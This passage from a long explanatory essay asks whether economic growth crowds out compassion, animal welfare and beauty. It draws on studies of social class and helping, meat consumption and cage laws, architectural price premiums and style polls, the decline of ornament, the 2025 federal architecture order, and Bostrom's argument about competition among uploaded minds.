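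Poor households became about 8 percentage points less likely to return a letter with each week since payday, while rich households showed no such pattern. After Andreoni and colleagues allowed for this and for the distance to a postbox, the gap between rich and poor households in returning the cards was 31 points. So part of the difference may be due to the strain of being short of money rather than less kindness. Education may also matter. *Educational attainment is associated with unconditional helping behaviour* reports that people in higher-status suburbs returned more lost letters, but return rates were more consistently associated with residents' education and occupations than with their economic resources.

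*Social class and prosociality* (2025), a meta-analysis led by Junhui Wu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, pooled 471 studies with 2.3 million participants. Higher-class people were slightly more helpful, with a correlation of 0.065. If class and helpfulness both follow bell curves, about 52% of people in the upper half of society are more helpful than the average person, compared with 48% in the lower half. When people acted in private, the correlation fell to 0.016. Wu (2025), in *People from Higher Social Classes are Slightly More Prosocial*, suggests that higher-class people may care more about their reputations, though few studies had tested this. The Dutch letters are evidence against that explanation, since nobody was watching.

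A very small average effect can hide larger effects that cancel out. Stark, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke reanalysed part of the same data in *Integrating the sociocultural and economic effects of social class on prosocial behavior*. They found that higher-class people compared more favourably when helping cost money, and less favourably when it meant helping someone in need face to face. Money makes it easier to donate to a hospice, for example, but not to sit with a patient, though both are compassionate. Piff may therefore have been right about some kinds of kindness.

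All these studies compare richer and poorer people in the same society. If poorer people are less helpful because they run short of money at the end of the month, growth would make people more helpful. It would have no effect if the cause is their lower rank, because doubling everyone's income would leave the ranking unchanged.

### Animals

Concern for animals is a harder test of compassion than concern for strangers. Markets give people a reason to be fair to strangers, who might one day have something to sell, but animals can't trade. A defender of growth would expect people to care more about animals once they are financially comfortable, while a critic would expect them to eat more meat as they get richer.

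The world produces about five times as much meat as it did in 1961, and almost twice as much per person. People now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, around nine in ten of them chickens. As China has grown richer, its supply of meat has risen from less than 5 kilograms per person in 1961 to around 60. To meet demand cheaply, farmers have moved animals indoors and packed them closely. In the Chinese city of Ezhou, one company raises pigs in a 26-storey tower designed to send more than a million a year to slaughter. Income isn't the only influence on how much meat people eat. Indians have also become much richer but still eat less than 10 kilograms a year on average, largely for religious and cultural reasons.

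In some rich countries, meat consumption has started to fall. Germans ate about 61 kilograms each in 2018 and about 53 in 2024, while Americans still eat around 100. But people can eat less meat by weight and still eat more animals. In Britain, people cut back on red and processed meat in the 2010s but ate slightly more poultry. A beef carcass weighs over 300 kilograms and a chicken carcass about 2, so replacing the meat of one cow takes more than 150 chickens, which usually live in worse conditions than cattle.

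Legal protection for farm animals has grown, mostly in rich countries. Britain passed an act against cruelty to cattle in 1822, early in its industrial growth. The European Union banned the barren battery cage from 2012, though it allows larger cages with perches and nests, and more than half of its hens now live outside cages. In the United States, the share of hens outside cages has risen from under 10% in 2010 to around 40%. In 2018 about 63% of Californian voters backed a law against selling eggs, pork and veal from closely confined animals, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2023.

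Before such laws, most shoppers bought the cheaper eggs. The same people seem to vote for better treatment but decline to pay for it when they shop, much as the egg-farm model predicts. This is some evidence that the market undervalued the hens, judged by people's own considered preferences. Voters may also have underestimated how much the law would add to their shopping bills, and their support has limits. In 2022 the Swiss, who are among the richest people in the world, rejected a ban on factory farming by 63% to 37%. In 2021 the European Commission promised to propose, by 2023, an end to caged farming, but it missed the deadline.

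It is hard to say how much of this comes from wealth and how much from pursuing growth. Wealth raises demand for meat and probably also support for protective laws. Competition to cut costs pushes farmers towards cages whether or not the economy is growing. The results look worse when judged by the animals' own interests, the strictest benchmark, than when judged by votes. Laws have made life somewhat better for hundreds of millions of hens, while the number of chickens raised indoors for meat has grown by tens of billions.

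## What people pay for beauty, and what they say they want

People's spending on beauty can differ from what they say they want, just as Californians bought eggs from caged hens but voted to ban the cages. Economists infer revealed preferences from what people do, such as paying more for a flat on a handsome square or moving to a city by the sea. They learn stated preferences by asking people, usually in a poll.

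Researchers infer revealed preferences from what people pay, and spending money gives people a reason to choose carefully. But a home on a handsome square may also be close to good schools and work, so researchers have to estimate how much of its price is due to the square's looks. Prices give more weight to rich buyers, who can bid more, and they reflect only choices among places that exist. As the façade example showed, the sale price also leaves out whatever the neighbours enjoy for free.

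A poll can cover things that nobody sells, and it gives a poor person's answer the same weight as a rich person's. But respondents can say they want something without giving anything up for it. Specification Online's *Three-quarters want more protection from development for UK countryside, new poll reveals* (2026) reports a survey for CPRE, a countryside charity, in which 75% of Britons wanted stronger protection for specific areas of land and less than 2% wanted weaker protection. When choosing where to live, 73% said they prioritised being near the countryside, a larger share than prioritised low council tax or good schools, but they didn't have to accept a higher tax bill or a worse school to give that answer.

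### Picturesque cities

In *Beautiful City* (2019), Carlino and Saiz tested whether attractive American cities gained more residents. To measure how picturesque each of 305 metropolitan areas was, they counted its photographs on Panoramio, a website for pictures of scenery and landmarks. In 2014 the site held about 3 million photographs of the United States, and its developers tried to keep out family snapshots. An earlier survey had found that people tend to rate buildings as more beautiful if photographers have taken many pictures nearby. As a second measure, they used a market-research survey of leisure trips.

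They measured how picturesque an area was by its number of photographs relative to its size. They found that when one area had twice as many as another, its population grew about 10 percentage points more between 1990 and 2010. Their detailed results imply a little less, around 7 to 9 points. Either way, picturesqueness predicted growth about as strongly as low taxes did.

Picturesque cities might have grown for other reasons, such as mild winters. Carlino and Saiz therefore allowed for each area's region, population, January temperature, rainfall, distance from the coast, taxes, income, unemployment, murder rate and patents, as well as its shares of graduates, immigrants and factory workers. The link between picturesqueness and growth remained after these adjustments, and also when they left out Orlando and Las Vegas and allowed for the growth of jobs in tourism.

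Growth might also have increased the number of photographs, since a growing city has more people with cameras. Carlino and Saiz therefore used only the part of the photograph count that leisure trips in 1992 could predict, because most of the growth they were studying came later. The estimated effect rose slightly. Cities that grow fast in one decade tend to grow fast in the next, so the researchers then controlled for growth in the 1980s, and the effect fell by about a fifth.

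These checks rule out reverse causation better than they rule out a third factor. Lively nightlife, for example, could have attracted both tourists in 1992 and residents afterwards. The travel survey also covered only the top 200 destinations, so Carlino and Saiz estimated the number of trips for about half their areas. They say they are sympathetic to a causal reading but cautious about it.

Even if the effect is causal, it is partly an effect of beauty that people can't create, such as a coastline, or can only protect, such as historic sites. Areas had more photographs if they had more coastline and historic sites, had less poverty and were farther from hazardous industry. Areas that had invested 10% more in parks and recreation had about 2.3% more leisure trips, but no more photographs.

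Population growth is also different from economic growth. Average incomes rose more slowly in picturesque areas, especially after Carlino and Saiz allowed for the graduates who moved there. House prices rose faster, with growth 16 percentage points higher at the 75th percentile of picturesqueness than at the 25th. Economists would expect this if people accept lower pay and more expensive housing to live somewhere beautiful, though picturesque cities may also attract people who prefer to work less. The findings are fairly strong evidence that people value attractive places, but weak evidence that such places make a country richer.

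Carlino and Saiz conclude that beautiful neighbourhoods flourished but that minorities were displaced. During the 1990s, rents within a kilometre of a tourist information office rose about 9% more than elsewhere in the same central cities, and the share of residents who were white and not Hispanic rose by about five percentage points more. Households that moved out because of the rent may have loved the area as much as those that replaced them.

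### The owner's gain and the neighbours' gain

Researchers can estimate what buyers pay for architecture by comparing sales of similar homes a few streets apart. *The economics of architecture* (Ahlfeldt, Pietrostefani and Zhang, 2026) pooled dozens of estimates. On average, buildings with distinctive design sold for 15% more than comparable ones, and properties near distinctive buildings gained about 9%. Distinctive buildings cost about 25% more to construct.

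The 15% is a share of the home's price, which includes the land, while the 25% is a share of the construction cost alone. If an ordinary house would sell for £400,000, distinctive design adds £60,000 to the price. With a construction cost of £160,000, the better design costs an extra £40,000 and the developer gains £20,000. With a construction cost of £300,000, it costs an extra £75,000 and the developer loses £15,000. The developer breaks even when construction costs £240,000, or 60% of the ordinary house's price. Developers therefore have more reason to build attractive homes where land is expensive.

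In the £300,000 case, just one neighbouring house of the same value could gain as much as £36,000, which is more than the developer would lose. The distinctive house would then be worth building overall, but the developer would still build the plain one. Adding one more handsome house to a street full of them would probably raise values by less, because the 9% is an average.

Ahlfeldt and colleagues put these figures into a model of a neighbourhood and found that the best subsidy was about 10% of construction costs, or between a third and a half of the extra cost of good design, and that a larger one would do harm. Economics Observatory's *Why don't we have nicer buildings* explains that distinctive buildings sell for more partly because they are scarce and partly because their buyers especially like them. As more are built, more of them go to people who don't much care, and less skilled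 developers design them. Ahlfeldt and colleagues also considered putting a large area under a single developer, much as Coase suggested, but warn that the developer could push up prices by building less.

*Distinctively different* (Ahlfeldt and Holman, 2018), an earlier study of 48 conservation areas in England, separated the owner's gain from the neighbours' more directly. Planning rules restrict changes to buildings in these areas. Ahlfeldt and Holman interviewed more than 500 residents about how distinctive each area looked and analysed about 7,900 property sales. Homes on either side of a conservation boundary share schools and trains, so a jump in price at the boundary probably reflects the look of the area and the rules that protect it. An increase of one standard deviation in distinctiveness raised prices by 6.6%, or about £16,000.

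In an earlier summary of the same research, Ahlfeldt and Holman reported that homes in conservation areas that residents called distinctive sold for about 10% more than homes just outside. Where residents found the area neither distinctive nor undistinctive, homes inside sold for about 10% less. Owners there faced restrictions, such as limits on how they could replace their windows, and got little in return. In distinctive areas, even plain houses built after 1945 sold at a premium, so their owners benefited from other people's architecture. Homes outside a conservation area sold for more if they had a view into it.

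Buyers differ in what they find attractive. *Beauty in the Eye of the Home-Owner* (Lindenthal, 2020) found that houses in Rotterdam were worth more when they matched the shape of neighbouring houses. But in nineteenth-century Boston, row houses with slightly unusual fronts sold for more. Between 2017 and 2021, flats in new Stockholm buildings with traditional designs sold for 5% to 6% more than similar flats, with the largest premium in the cheaper part of the market.

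### Polls about building styles

Polls usually find that the public prefers traditional buildings, but the size of the majority depends heavily on the question. For the National Civic Art Society's *Americans' Preferred Architecture for Federal Buildings* (2020), the Harris Poll showed 2,039 American adults seven pairs of photographs, each with one traditional and one modern government building, and asked which they would prefer for a federal courthouse or office. The society, which campaigns for classical architecture, reported that 72% preferred a traditional look, with almost no difference between Republicans and Democrats.

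The 72% is an average across the seven pairs. The share choosing the traditional building ranged from 83%, for the columned National Archives against a grey concrete office block, to 58%, where the modern building was a courthouse in Newport News. The modern buildings that did best had red brick or blue-tinted glass. The society's staff and pollsters matched the photographs for features such as sky colour and camera angle, but a different choice of buildings could have changed the average substantially.

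For *Americans show little preference between classical and modern federal buildings* (2024), the polling company Verasight asked about style in words and let people say they had no preference, which almost half did. Of those who expressed a preference, about 55% chose classical. People who care little about the word "classical" may still dislike a blocky concrete building when they see one.

British polls have similar problems. Robert Adam, an architect whose practice specialises in traditional design, reviewed them in Works in Progress' *Architectural preferences in the UK* (2005) and found that support for modern designs ranged from almost nothing to 33%. The highest figure came from a poll that asked whether people liked "modern architecture", but interviews had shown that many people take "modern" to mean whatever builders are putting up now. His practice later paid for a YouGov survey,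 described in Dezeen's *People prefer traditionally designed buildings* (2009). The headline figure of 77% in favour of traditional buildings left out the 12% who declined to choose, and including them lowers it to about 68%. Policy Exchange, which published *Overwhelming public support for 'traditional' building design*, is a right-leaning think tank that has campaigned for more beautiful housing.

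| Source | Who answered | What they had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Civic Art Society | 2,039 Americans, 2020 | Choose between photographs of government buildings | 72% of choices traditional |
| Verasight | 1,000 Americans, 2024 | State a preference in words for a new federal building in their town | 46% no preference, 29% classical, 24% modern |
| Dezeen | 1,042 British adults, 2009 | Choose a building design | 77% traditional among those who chose |
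| Policy Exchange | British public | Pick a favourite from ten housing styles, five of them from the 1900s or earlier | 84% chose one of the older five |
| Works in Progress | 829 British adults, 1998 | Choose from pictures of six types of house | 4.5% chose a modern design |

Some designers think these polls measure the wrong thing. Crook's *Do people really prefer traditional architecture* quotes a campaigner from Humanise, which the designer Thomas Heatherwick founded to oppose boring buildings. She argues that people want interesting buildings and don't mind whether they are old or new. The Newport News result gives her argument some support. Older buildings also have an unfair advantage in these polls, because people have had a century or more to demolish the bad ones.

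There is probably a real gap between public and professional taste, although much of the evidence comes from people who design or promote traditional buildings. The best evidence comes instead from architects' main professional body, the American Institute of Architects. In 2007 it commissioned a poll of about 2,200 people on their favourite American buildings, and only 12 of the top 50 looked modern. The institute now opposes an executive order of August 2025 that makes classical and traditional styles the preferred ones for federal buildings. Its *Design Freedom for Federal Architecture* (2026) defends innovation and public oversight. Architects can object to a compulsory style without disliking it, so this opposition is weak evidence of their taste.

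If the gap is real, some people are getting buildings they don't like, but growth isn't necessarily the cause. Adam notes that housebuilders, who sell to the people who will live in the houses, mostly build traditional ones, while other kinds of building are overwhelmingly modern. This suggests that buildings match popular taste fairly closely when the people who use them are also the buyers. Even then, sales may overstate the preference for traditional houses, since some buyers who like modern houses may choose traditional ones because they will be easier to resell.

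### Arts spending and income

Richer people go to more concerts and museums than poorer people in the same country, though education predicts attendance better than income does. Carlino and Saiz argue that rising incomes among educated Americans increased the demand for live performances. But estimates differ on whether a 1% rise in income raises ticket sales by more or less than 1%. People with high salaries can afford the opera, but they give up more earnings when they spend an evening there instead of working.

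Arts spending does not reliably take a larger share of a country's income as its economy grows. Arts and culture made up about 4.2% of American GDP in 2023, or nearly $1.2 trillion. That share, which covers films, broadcasting and streaming as well as theatres and museums, had barely changed since the early 2010s, while output per person rose by about a fifth. Spending therefore kept pace with income, but because live performance gets more expensive as wages rise across the economy (the cost disease), it would buy only about as much live performance as before.

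Comparisons between countries are less clear. Swedish households spend a much larger share of their budgets on recreation and culture than Greek ones, but that category includes sports equipment and pets. Hungary and Estonia spend a larger share of their public budgets on culture than Germany or Ireland, which are richer. In England, councils' spending on culture per person, adjusted for inflation, roughly halved between 2010 and 2023, although output per person rose slightly. So higher income makes it easier to fund the arts, but governments still decide whether to do so.

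Spending can also be a poor measure of how much art people enjoy. Americans spend about a third less on recorded music than they did in 1999, after inflation, but a cheap subscription now gives them around 100 million tracks. Listeners have gained, while many musicians have lost income.

### Does beauty compete with growth or attract it?

A city can use beauty to attract residents, but many of them come from other cities. If 10,000 graduates move to Denver for its mountains, places such as Cleveland lose them. The country becomes more productive only if the graduates do better work in Denver, and the slower growth of incomes in picturesque areas suggests that many don't. They may still be better off, because they cared more about living near mountains than about earning more.

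Beauty competes with growth more clearly when people block new housing to protect how a neighbourhood looks. Broockman, Elmendorf and Kalla (2026), in *How sociotropic aesthetic judgments drive opposition to dense housing development*, found that many American voters think dense housing looks out of place in low-density neighbourhoods, including ones where they don't live. Their experiments suggest that these concerns are sincere and reduce support for building. When the resulting lack of housing keeps workers out of cities where they would earn more, the country gives up some output for appearance. In such cases a growth-oriented society gives beauty considerable weight, possibly too much in the view of people who can't find a home.

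Better design could ease the conflict. In survey experiments in *Political Architecture* (2025), people were more willing to support new buildings that matched their surroundings in height and style. A pollster writing in Shelter's *Build, build, build (but don't forget quality)* reports that unpopular designs cut support for new homes by 64% in a British survey. If attractive buildings get permission more easily, spending more on their appearance could increase both housing and output.

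Society may supply too few beautiful places even when people pay a lot for them. If builders could freely add streets like those in a lovely old quarter, the premium for living there should fall until it roughly matched the extra cost of building that way, so a high premium could mean that they are building too few. There may be no way to create more sea views, so a high price for one doesn't show that builders have failed to supply enough. We can test for undersupply by comparing what one more handsome building would cost with what everyone affected would pay for it. On that test, the 10% subsidy that Ahlfeldt and colleagues recommend implies that markets supply too little good architecture, but not drastically too little. Their estimate relies on property prices, so it largely misses the enjoyment of people who only pass through, and it gives little weight to those who love a street but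 can't afford to live there.

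## Why buildings became plainer as countries grew richer

Between the 1920s and the 1950s, ornament disappeared from most new public and commercial buildings in rich countries. Ornament here means the parts of a building shaped mainly for their looks, such as carved capitals, cornices and patterned brickwork. Property prices can show economists what buyers will pay for a handsome building, but not why builders stopped adding ornament. Critics often treat its disappearance as proof that prosperous societies neglect beauty.

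There are two main explanations. The supply explanation is that the cost disease made handmade ornament too expensive. The demand explanation is that clients and architects stopped wanting ornament under the influence of modernism, the movement that also produced abstract painting and atonal music.

### Did ornament become too expensive?

Samuel Hughes, a researcher at the Centre for Policy Studies, a London think tank, argues in Works in Progress' *The beauty of concrete* (2024) that the supply explanation is largely wrong. He accepts that ornament took a great deal of labour before industrialisation. A craftsman modelled the architect's drawing in clay, and often cast the model in plaster. Carvers then copied it in stone by hand, guided by a pointing machine, a frame of needles that showed them how deep to cut. One designer could therefore provide work for many carvers. Augustus Pugin,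 for example, designed virtually every detail of the Palace of Westminster but did not carve any of it himself.

Moulds could have produced thousands of cheap copies in plaster or clay. Hughes thinks few workshops did this on a large scale because transport costs largely limited their sales to their own town, where people put up only a few buildings a year.

In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, manufacturers found ways to save labour on most kinds of ornament.

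| Material | What changed | What still took skilled handwork |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | Steam-powered milling machines cut mouldings in seconds that had taken carvers hours | Shapes too complex for a spinning cutter or a lathe |
| Natural stone | Planing machines shaped column shafts and simple mouldings | Capitals, pinnacles and anything with overhanging parts |
| Cast stone, a concrete containing crushed stone | Factories moulded convincing imitations of carved stone | The original model |
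| Terracotta, or fired clay | A few huge American firms each supplied a region thousands of miles across | The original model, which architects of skyscrapers often had made specially |

Railways let these factories reach distant customers. Hughes estimates that the cost of moving goods overland fell by about 95%, but he bases this on passenger fares, and one of them looks wrong. He puts first-class rail travel in the 1880s at 0.15 pence a mile, when even a cheap third-class fare in Britain was a penny a mile. Trains carried goods far more cheaply than carts, so his argument still holds, but the size of the fall in cost is uncertain.

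Ornament then spread to people who could not have afforded it before. Ordinary houses of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries were mostly simple, but by the late nineteenth century even tenements for the poor had richly decorated stucco fronts. European economies and the use of ornament grew together from about 1830 to 1914.

The organisations that later gave up ornament were the ones that could most easily have paid for it. Hughes finds that government offices, company headquarters and concert halls became plain, while mass-market British houses still have carved brackets, patterned tiles and decorative brickwork much like those of the 1930s. If rising costs had driven ornament out, it should have disappeared from the cheapest buildings first.

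This is Hughes's best evidence, though houses and ministries need different kinds of ornament. A housebuilder can order a stock wooden bracket, but a ministry would once have wanted carved stone, which did become more expensive. Hughes concedes that the supply explanation may be partly right about stone. A robot that can do about 95% of the carving, with 6 to 12 times a human carver's output, came only in the 2020s, from the New York company Monumental Labs. But the price of carved stone does not explain why ministries didn't switch to cast stone, which most people can't tell from carved stone.

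In Marginal Revolution's *Why Did We Stop Building Beautiful?*, the economist Alex Tabarrok points out a larger gap, which is that Hughes gives no prices for ornament. Tabarrok still agrees that tastes must have changed, because the growth that causes the cost disease also makes people richer. People have kept buying more medical care and education as prices rose, and they could have done the same with ornament.

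A reader quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Modern Architecture* defends the supply explanation by citing Hammersmith Bridge in London, which cost about £80,000 in the 1880s (roughly £9 million in today's money) and might now cost more than £150 million to repair. But the same reader mentions a much smaller modern footbridge over the Thames that cost £18 million. If plain bridges have also become far more expensive, a general rise in construction costs can't explain why ornament in particular disappeared.

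### Glass walls and rentable floors

Hughes's history covers the cost of making ornament but leaves out the cost of a wall that can carry it. In *Mass production of ornamentation and its recent decline* (2024), a MetaFilter thread about his essay, readers objected that a glass-clad tower has nowhere to attach a stone garland.

Such towers have glass-and-metal curtain walls, which hang from the frame and support only their own weight. In *Why skyscrapers became glass boxes*, Brian Potter explains that these walls appealed to developers because thin walls leave more floor to rent, and light ones need thinner beams and smaller foundations. A tower measuring 30 metres by 30 on the outside would have about 829 square metres of floor per storey with walls 60 centimetres thick, and 888, or 7% more, with walls 10 centimetres thick. According to Potter, the extra rent more than made up for higher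 heating and cooling bills.

Potter also argues that most tenants care little about the outside of a building, a point the Toronto developer Donnelly discusses in *Nobody looks above the third floor* (2025). This is the façade problem again, with passers-by in place of the neighbours. Thick walls also take up floor space, which is worth more in a rich city, so growth makes them more expensive even if the ornament on them costs no more than before.

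The dates limit how much this can explain. The architecture magazine Domus (2026) reports that the curtain wall spread widely only after the Second World War, by which time many architects had already given up ornament. In a university thesis, Nadibaidze traces the plain box to 1920s Germany, which had a housing shortage, government money and a group of modernist architects. Plain blocks may not have been clearly cheaper or faster to build at the time. They became standard for New York offices only in the 1950s and 1960s, after fluorescent lighting and air-conditioning made very deep buildings practical. Taste therefore seems to have changed first, and economics later helped to make the change permanent.

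Builders also made many buildings plain that are not towers. Several MetaFilter readers replied that a glass tower still has a lobby and lower floors that people see from the street, and that cities are full of new buildings of four to eight storeys. The blogger Kevin Drum, on his site Jabberwocking, thinks that complaints about modern architecture are almost always about skyscrapers, and that both cost and taste made skyscrapers plain. But Hughes's comparison includes schools, art galleries and universities, few of which need to earn as much rent as possible from their floor space.

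The Soviet Union dropped ornament without any pressure from landlords or markets. Under Stalin its architects had built ornate apartment blocks and towers, but in 1955 the government condemned such "excesses" and ordered cheaper, standardised building so that it could house people faster. This is a clearer case of a growth-oriented society trading beauty for output than anything in Manhattan. The factory methods still left some room for decoration. In Tashkent, builders later covered the ends of many concrete apartment blocks with mosaics.

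### When cheap ornament stopped marking rank

The economist Scott Sumner, in Econlib's *That's the Style*, observes that clothes, cars, furniture and teapots also became simpler in the twentieth century. Women gave up corsets and elaborate dresses without any architect forcing them to. Sumner concludes that the public wants modernism, so there is no market failure to explain. His examples are good evidence of a broad change in taste, but people don't choose the office blocks around them as they choose their teapots, and in polls most people who express a preference choose traditional buildings.

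Ornament once marked rank so clearly that some societies regulated it. According to an essay in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, sumptuary laws controlled how people of different ranks could dress and decorate their houses. In Astral Codex Ten's *Whither Tartaria*, the blogger Scott Alexander suggests that rich people may have begun to display taste instead of wealth once industry made ornament cheap. A richly decorated house no longer showed that its owner was wealthy when a clerk's house could have stucco garlands too. On this account, the rich needed art whose merits were hard to see and whose rules outsiders would struggle to learn. Plain buildings suited this purpose because it takes some training to tell an excellent one from a dull one.

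Hughes likes this theory but doubts its mechanism. In Works in Progress' *Cheap ornament and status games* (2026), he points out that sculpture, music and literature turned modernist at about the same time as architecture, though their costs had not changed in the same way. Marble statues never became cheap, and a life-size one can still cost £250,000. The middle classes had been able to afford serious literature for generations, because lending libraries charged about one twenty-fifth of the price of a book.

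The rich did not lead the move to modernism either. British architecture schools switched to modernism in the early 1930s, when the country had barely ten fully modernist private houses and wealthy buyers still wanted Georgian or Tudor styles. The modernist architect Mies van der Rohe kept designing traditional houses for a time because he needed the money. Opera has wealthy patrons, but only one of the fifty most-performed operas dates from after 1914, and none is modernist. Hughes thinks modernism may well be a way of displaying taste, but he says he doesn't yet have a good theory of how it became one.

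The theory might work better if architects, critics and professors started the fashion and the rich followed once it carried prestige. People in these professions usually have more education than money, so they gain the most when taste counts for more than wealth. This would fit what Hughes reports about the architecture schools, but it would not explain why sculptors changed style while marble was still expensive.

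If some version of the status theory is right, growth made buildings plainer by changing taste, not by making ornament more expensive. Higher productivity made ornament cheap, so it no longer marked rank, and the people who commission prominent buildings lost interest in it. Everyone else could have liked ornament as much as ever but seen less of it. The theory also implies that ornament would last longest in ordinary housing, as it has.

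The timing is harder to explain, because ornament had been getting cheaper since about 1830 but banks and ministries stayed ornate for another eighty years or more. Plainness can also become fashionable while ornament is still expensive. In sixteenth-century Japan, when only the rich could afford elaborate decoration, some of the country's richest men prized small tea rooms with rough clay walls.

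Plain buildings can also come from people who care a great deal about beauty. Barnabas Calder, an architectural historian writing for the University of Liverpool, defends Brutalism, the heavy concrete style of the 1950s to 1970s. He describes how carefully its architects composed the shapes of their buildings, and considers the carpentry of the concrete moulds for London's National Theatre equal to any earlier building craft. If he is right, people disagree about these buildings partly because they have different ideas of beauty.

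### Did only the handsome buildings survive?

Drum objects that old buildings might look better than new ones only because people have demolished the ugly ones, and gives the Pantheon as an example of how unusual the survivors are. Most Roman buildings are gone, but the Pantheon became a church before looters could strip it.

Hughes tested the idea in Works in Progress' *Against the survival of the prettiest* (2022). He looked at old photographs, including 95,000 aerial pictures of Britain from the early twentieth century, and did not find large numbers of ugly buildings that have since vanished. He also looked at places where most buildings still stand. Much of nineteenth-century Paris and Amsterdam survives, and only a minority of Britain's Victorian and Edwardian buildings have been lost. Bombing in the Second World War destroyed about 5% of British buildings.

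A high survival rate limits the bias unless demolition was very selective. Suppose 30 of every 100 Victorian buildings were ugly, and people later demolished 25 of the 100. If ugly buildings were twice as likely to be demolished as handsome ones, about 25% of the remaining buildings would be ugly, so Victorian architecture would look slightly better than it was. But if people demolished only ugly buildings, the share would fall to about 7%. Hughes therefore needs the photographs as well as the survival rates.

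The objection is stronger for older periods. Hughes accepts that it applies to the homes of the rural poor, since nearly all of those built before about 1600 have disappeared. The losses can be even greater outside Europe. Res Obscura's *Why they stopped building wooden stupas* notes that most ancient buildings were made of wood, thatch or mud brick, so the surviving stone ones are not a fair sample. Hughes's best answer for the Middle Ages is England's roughly 8,000 surviving medieval churches. Few parishes replaced their churches after the Reformation, so these survived more or less regardless of their looks, and he doubts that any of them are ugly.

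Hughes's critics question whether he can judge this by eye. *Trads Forget the Past at Their Peril*, a reply to Hughes published by Failed Architecture, argues that painters such as Canaletto flattered cities for wealthy customers. Written records describe sheds, workshops and filth, and the architect Nicholas Hawksmoor called the London of his time "a Chaos of Dirty Rotten Sheds". Hughes claimed that the slums Britain later cleared were not particularly ugly as architecture, but people who saw them when they were slums thought otherwise.

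According to the same reply, taste may follow familiarity. Christopher Wren, who rebuilt St Paul's Cathedral after the Great Fire of 1666, thought that people come to love whatever they are used to. His classical designs struck many contemporaries as foreign. Ruskin later despised the Georgian terraces of Gower Street, but buyers now pay a fortune for houses like them. If Wren was right, people may one day love today's office blocks, and some have already grown fond of Brutalism.

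Familiarity is probably not the whole explanation. Scott Alexander quotes a study of courthouses that concluded that most people other than architects had disliked modern design "for almost a century", long enough for several generations to get used to it. Survivorship bias also matters less for judging ornament than for judging beauty, because a photograph of a street in 1900 shows the cornices even though it can't prove that the street was lovely.

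### An order for classical federal buildings

On 28 August 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14344, *Making Federal Architecture Beautiful Again* (Federal Register, 2025). It covers federal courthouses and agency headquarters, all federal public buildings in and around Washington, and most others that cost over $50 million. The order makes classical and traditional styles the preferred choice for these buildings across the country. In the District of Columbia, officials must use classical architecture unless exceptional factors require something else. The order's definition of "classical" includes Art Deco.

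The order still allows other styles. Before approving a design in one of them, the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings, must give the president at least 30 days' notice, explain why the design is as beautiful as the alternatives, and compare their lifetime costs. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Trump had signed a similar order in 2020, which President Biden revoked in 2021.

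The order also changes who is supposed to decide what looks good. Under principles from 1962, design was supposed to flow from architects to the government, but now architects are supposed to follow the government's needs and the public's preferences. When officials consider whether a building commands the respect of "the general public", they must leave out the views of artists, architects, engineers and critics. But the order doesn't require them to ask the rest of the public, for example by running a poll.

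The American Institute of Architects objected that the order would limit design choices and give communities less say, according to Buildings' *Executive Order*. The loss of local say is a serious concern, because a town that wants a modern courthouse now has to overcome a federal presumption against one. Supporters could reply that architects' preferences had already overridden local ones. They could point to a figure Scott Alexander cites, that 92% of new federal buildings were modern.

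The first major new design under the order appeared in June 2026, for a courthouse in Chattanooga, Tennessee. Holland, reporting for CNN, described it as a muscular Art Deco Greek temple and said it would open in 2030. The campaigners at the National Civic Art Society called it a triumph. The GSA had announced in February that its plans for the courthouse would save $117 million, but the architects were still working on the design, so this is poor evidence that classical buildings are cheap. The GSA also reported that a senator praised a classical courthouse in Huntsville, Alabama, at its dedication for advancing the same policy, but that building's design seems to predate the order. It is too early to know whether the public will like the results or what they will cost.

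Federal courthouses are evidence against blaming markets for plain buildings. The government adopted modernist designs for them in the 1960s even though it did not have to please tenants or make a profit. It can also return to building them with columns without noticeably reducing economic growth.

### Other arts and other countries

Ornament declined in many countries, but this may count as only one event because modernism spread from a few European cities to most of the world within about fifty years. Brazil and Britain are therefore not independent tests of how growth affects architecture. A better test would compare how quickly countries gave up ornament with how rich, unequal or market-based they were. Scott Alexander has the impression that richer and more democratic countries have more modern buildings, but he offers no data.

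Growth made other arts abundant. A new book in early nineteenth-century England, where most people were poor, cost the equivalent of £20 to £40 by Hughes's estimate. Photography gave ordinary families portraits of their ancestors, which only a small elite had owned before. Scott Alexander notes that pop songs still rhyme, and that films and computer games are full of heroes, colour and elaborate scenery. People who like these things can buy them cheaply, whatever critics think.

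Someone who dislikes atonal music can play Mozart at home, but someone who dislikes an office block has to walk past it every day. This difference suggests that growing societies supply beauty well when people can choose it for themselves and less reliably when one person chooses it for everyone else, which is a narrower claim than the critics make. Victorian owners also had little direct reason to please passers-by, but many paid for ornament to impress people whose opinion mattered to them, and passers-by enjoyed it for free. When ornament stopped impressing those people, owners stopped paying for it, and passers-by lost it too.

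## Would long-run competition eliminate art, leisure and compassion?

The selection argument extends the question from a century or two of building to thousands or millions of years. People who spend part of their resources on art, leisure or kindness have to compete with people who spend everything on surviving and expanding, and the second group may end up with almost all the resources. The threat comes more from rivals than from growth, because a rich society could spend half its income on music forever unless enemies forced it to spend that money on defence.

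The best-known version of this argument is in Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He challenged the belief that evolution will keep producing worthwhile things because it has already produced minds, language and culture. That record may have been luck, because any creatures able to study their own past will find that life on their planet evolved far enough to produce them, however often it failed elsewhere. Bostrom thought nobody had good grounds for confidence about the future, though he did not predict disaster.

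### Minds for hire and endless work

Bostrom's first scenario begins with uploading, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run the person as a computer program. Uploaded people can copy themselves in moments. Engineers then learn to separate a mind into modules, such as those that handle arithmetic or language, and to connect modules from different people. An upload that needs its accounts done hires an arithmetic module instead of knowing any arithmetic. Later it hires one module to speak for it and another to manage its life. Some uploads prefer to do these things themselves, as some people like to knit their own cardigans, but more efficient rivals gradually drive them out. Eventually only modules and strange combinations of modules remain. Their society could be immensely rich and inventive, but if none of them were conscious, nobody would enjoy it.

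Human-like minds would survive if they turned out to be the most efficient combination of mental modules. For example, an arithmetic module might work well only with the language module it developed alongside. Bostrom accepts this possibility but suspects that human minds are the best design only for brains made of nerve cells. Consciousness might also survive in unfamiliar minds if any system clever enough to understand itself is conscious, but nobody knows whether that is true.

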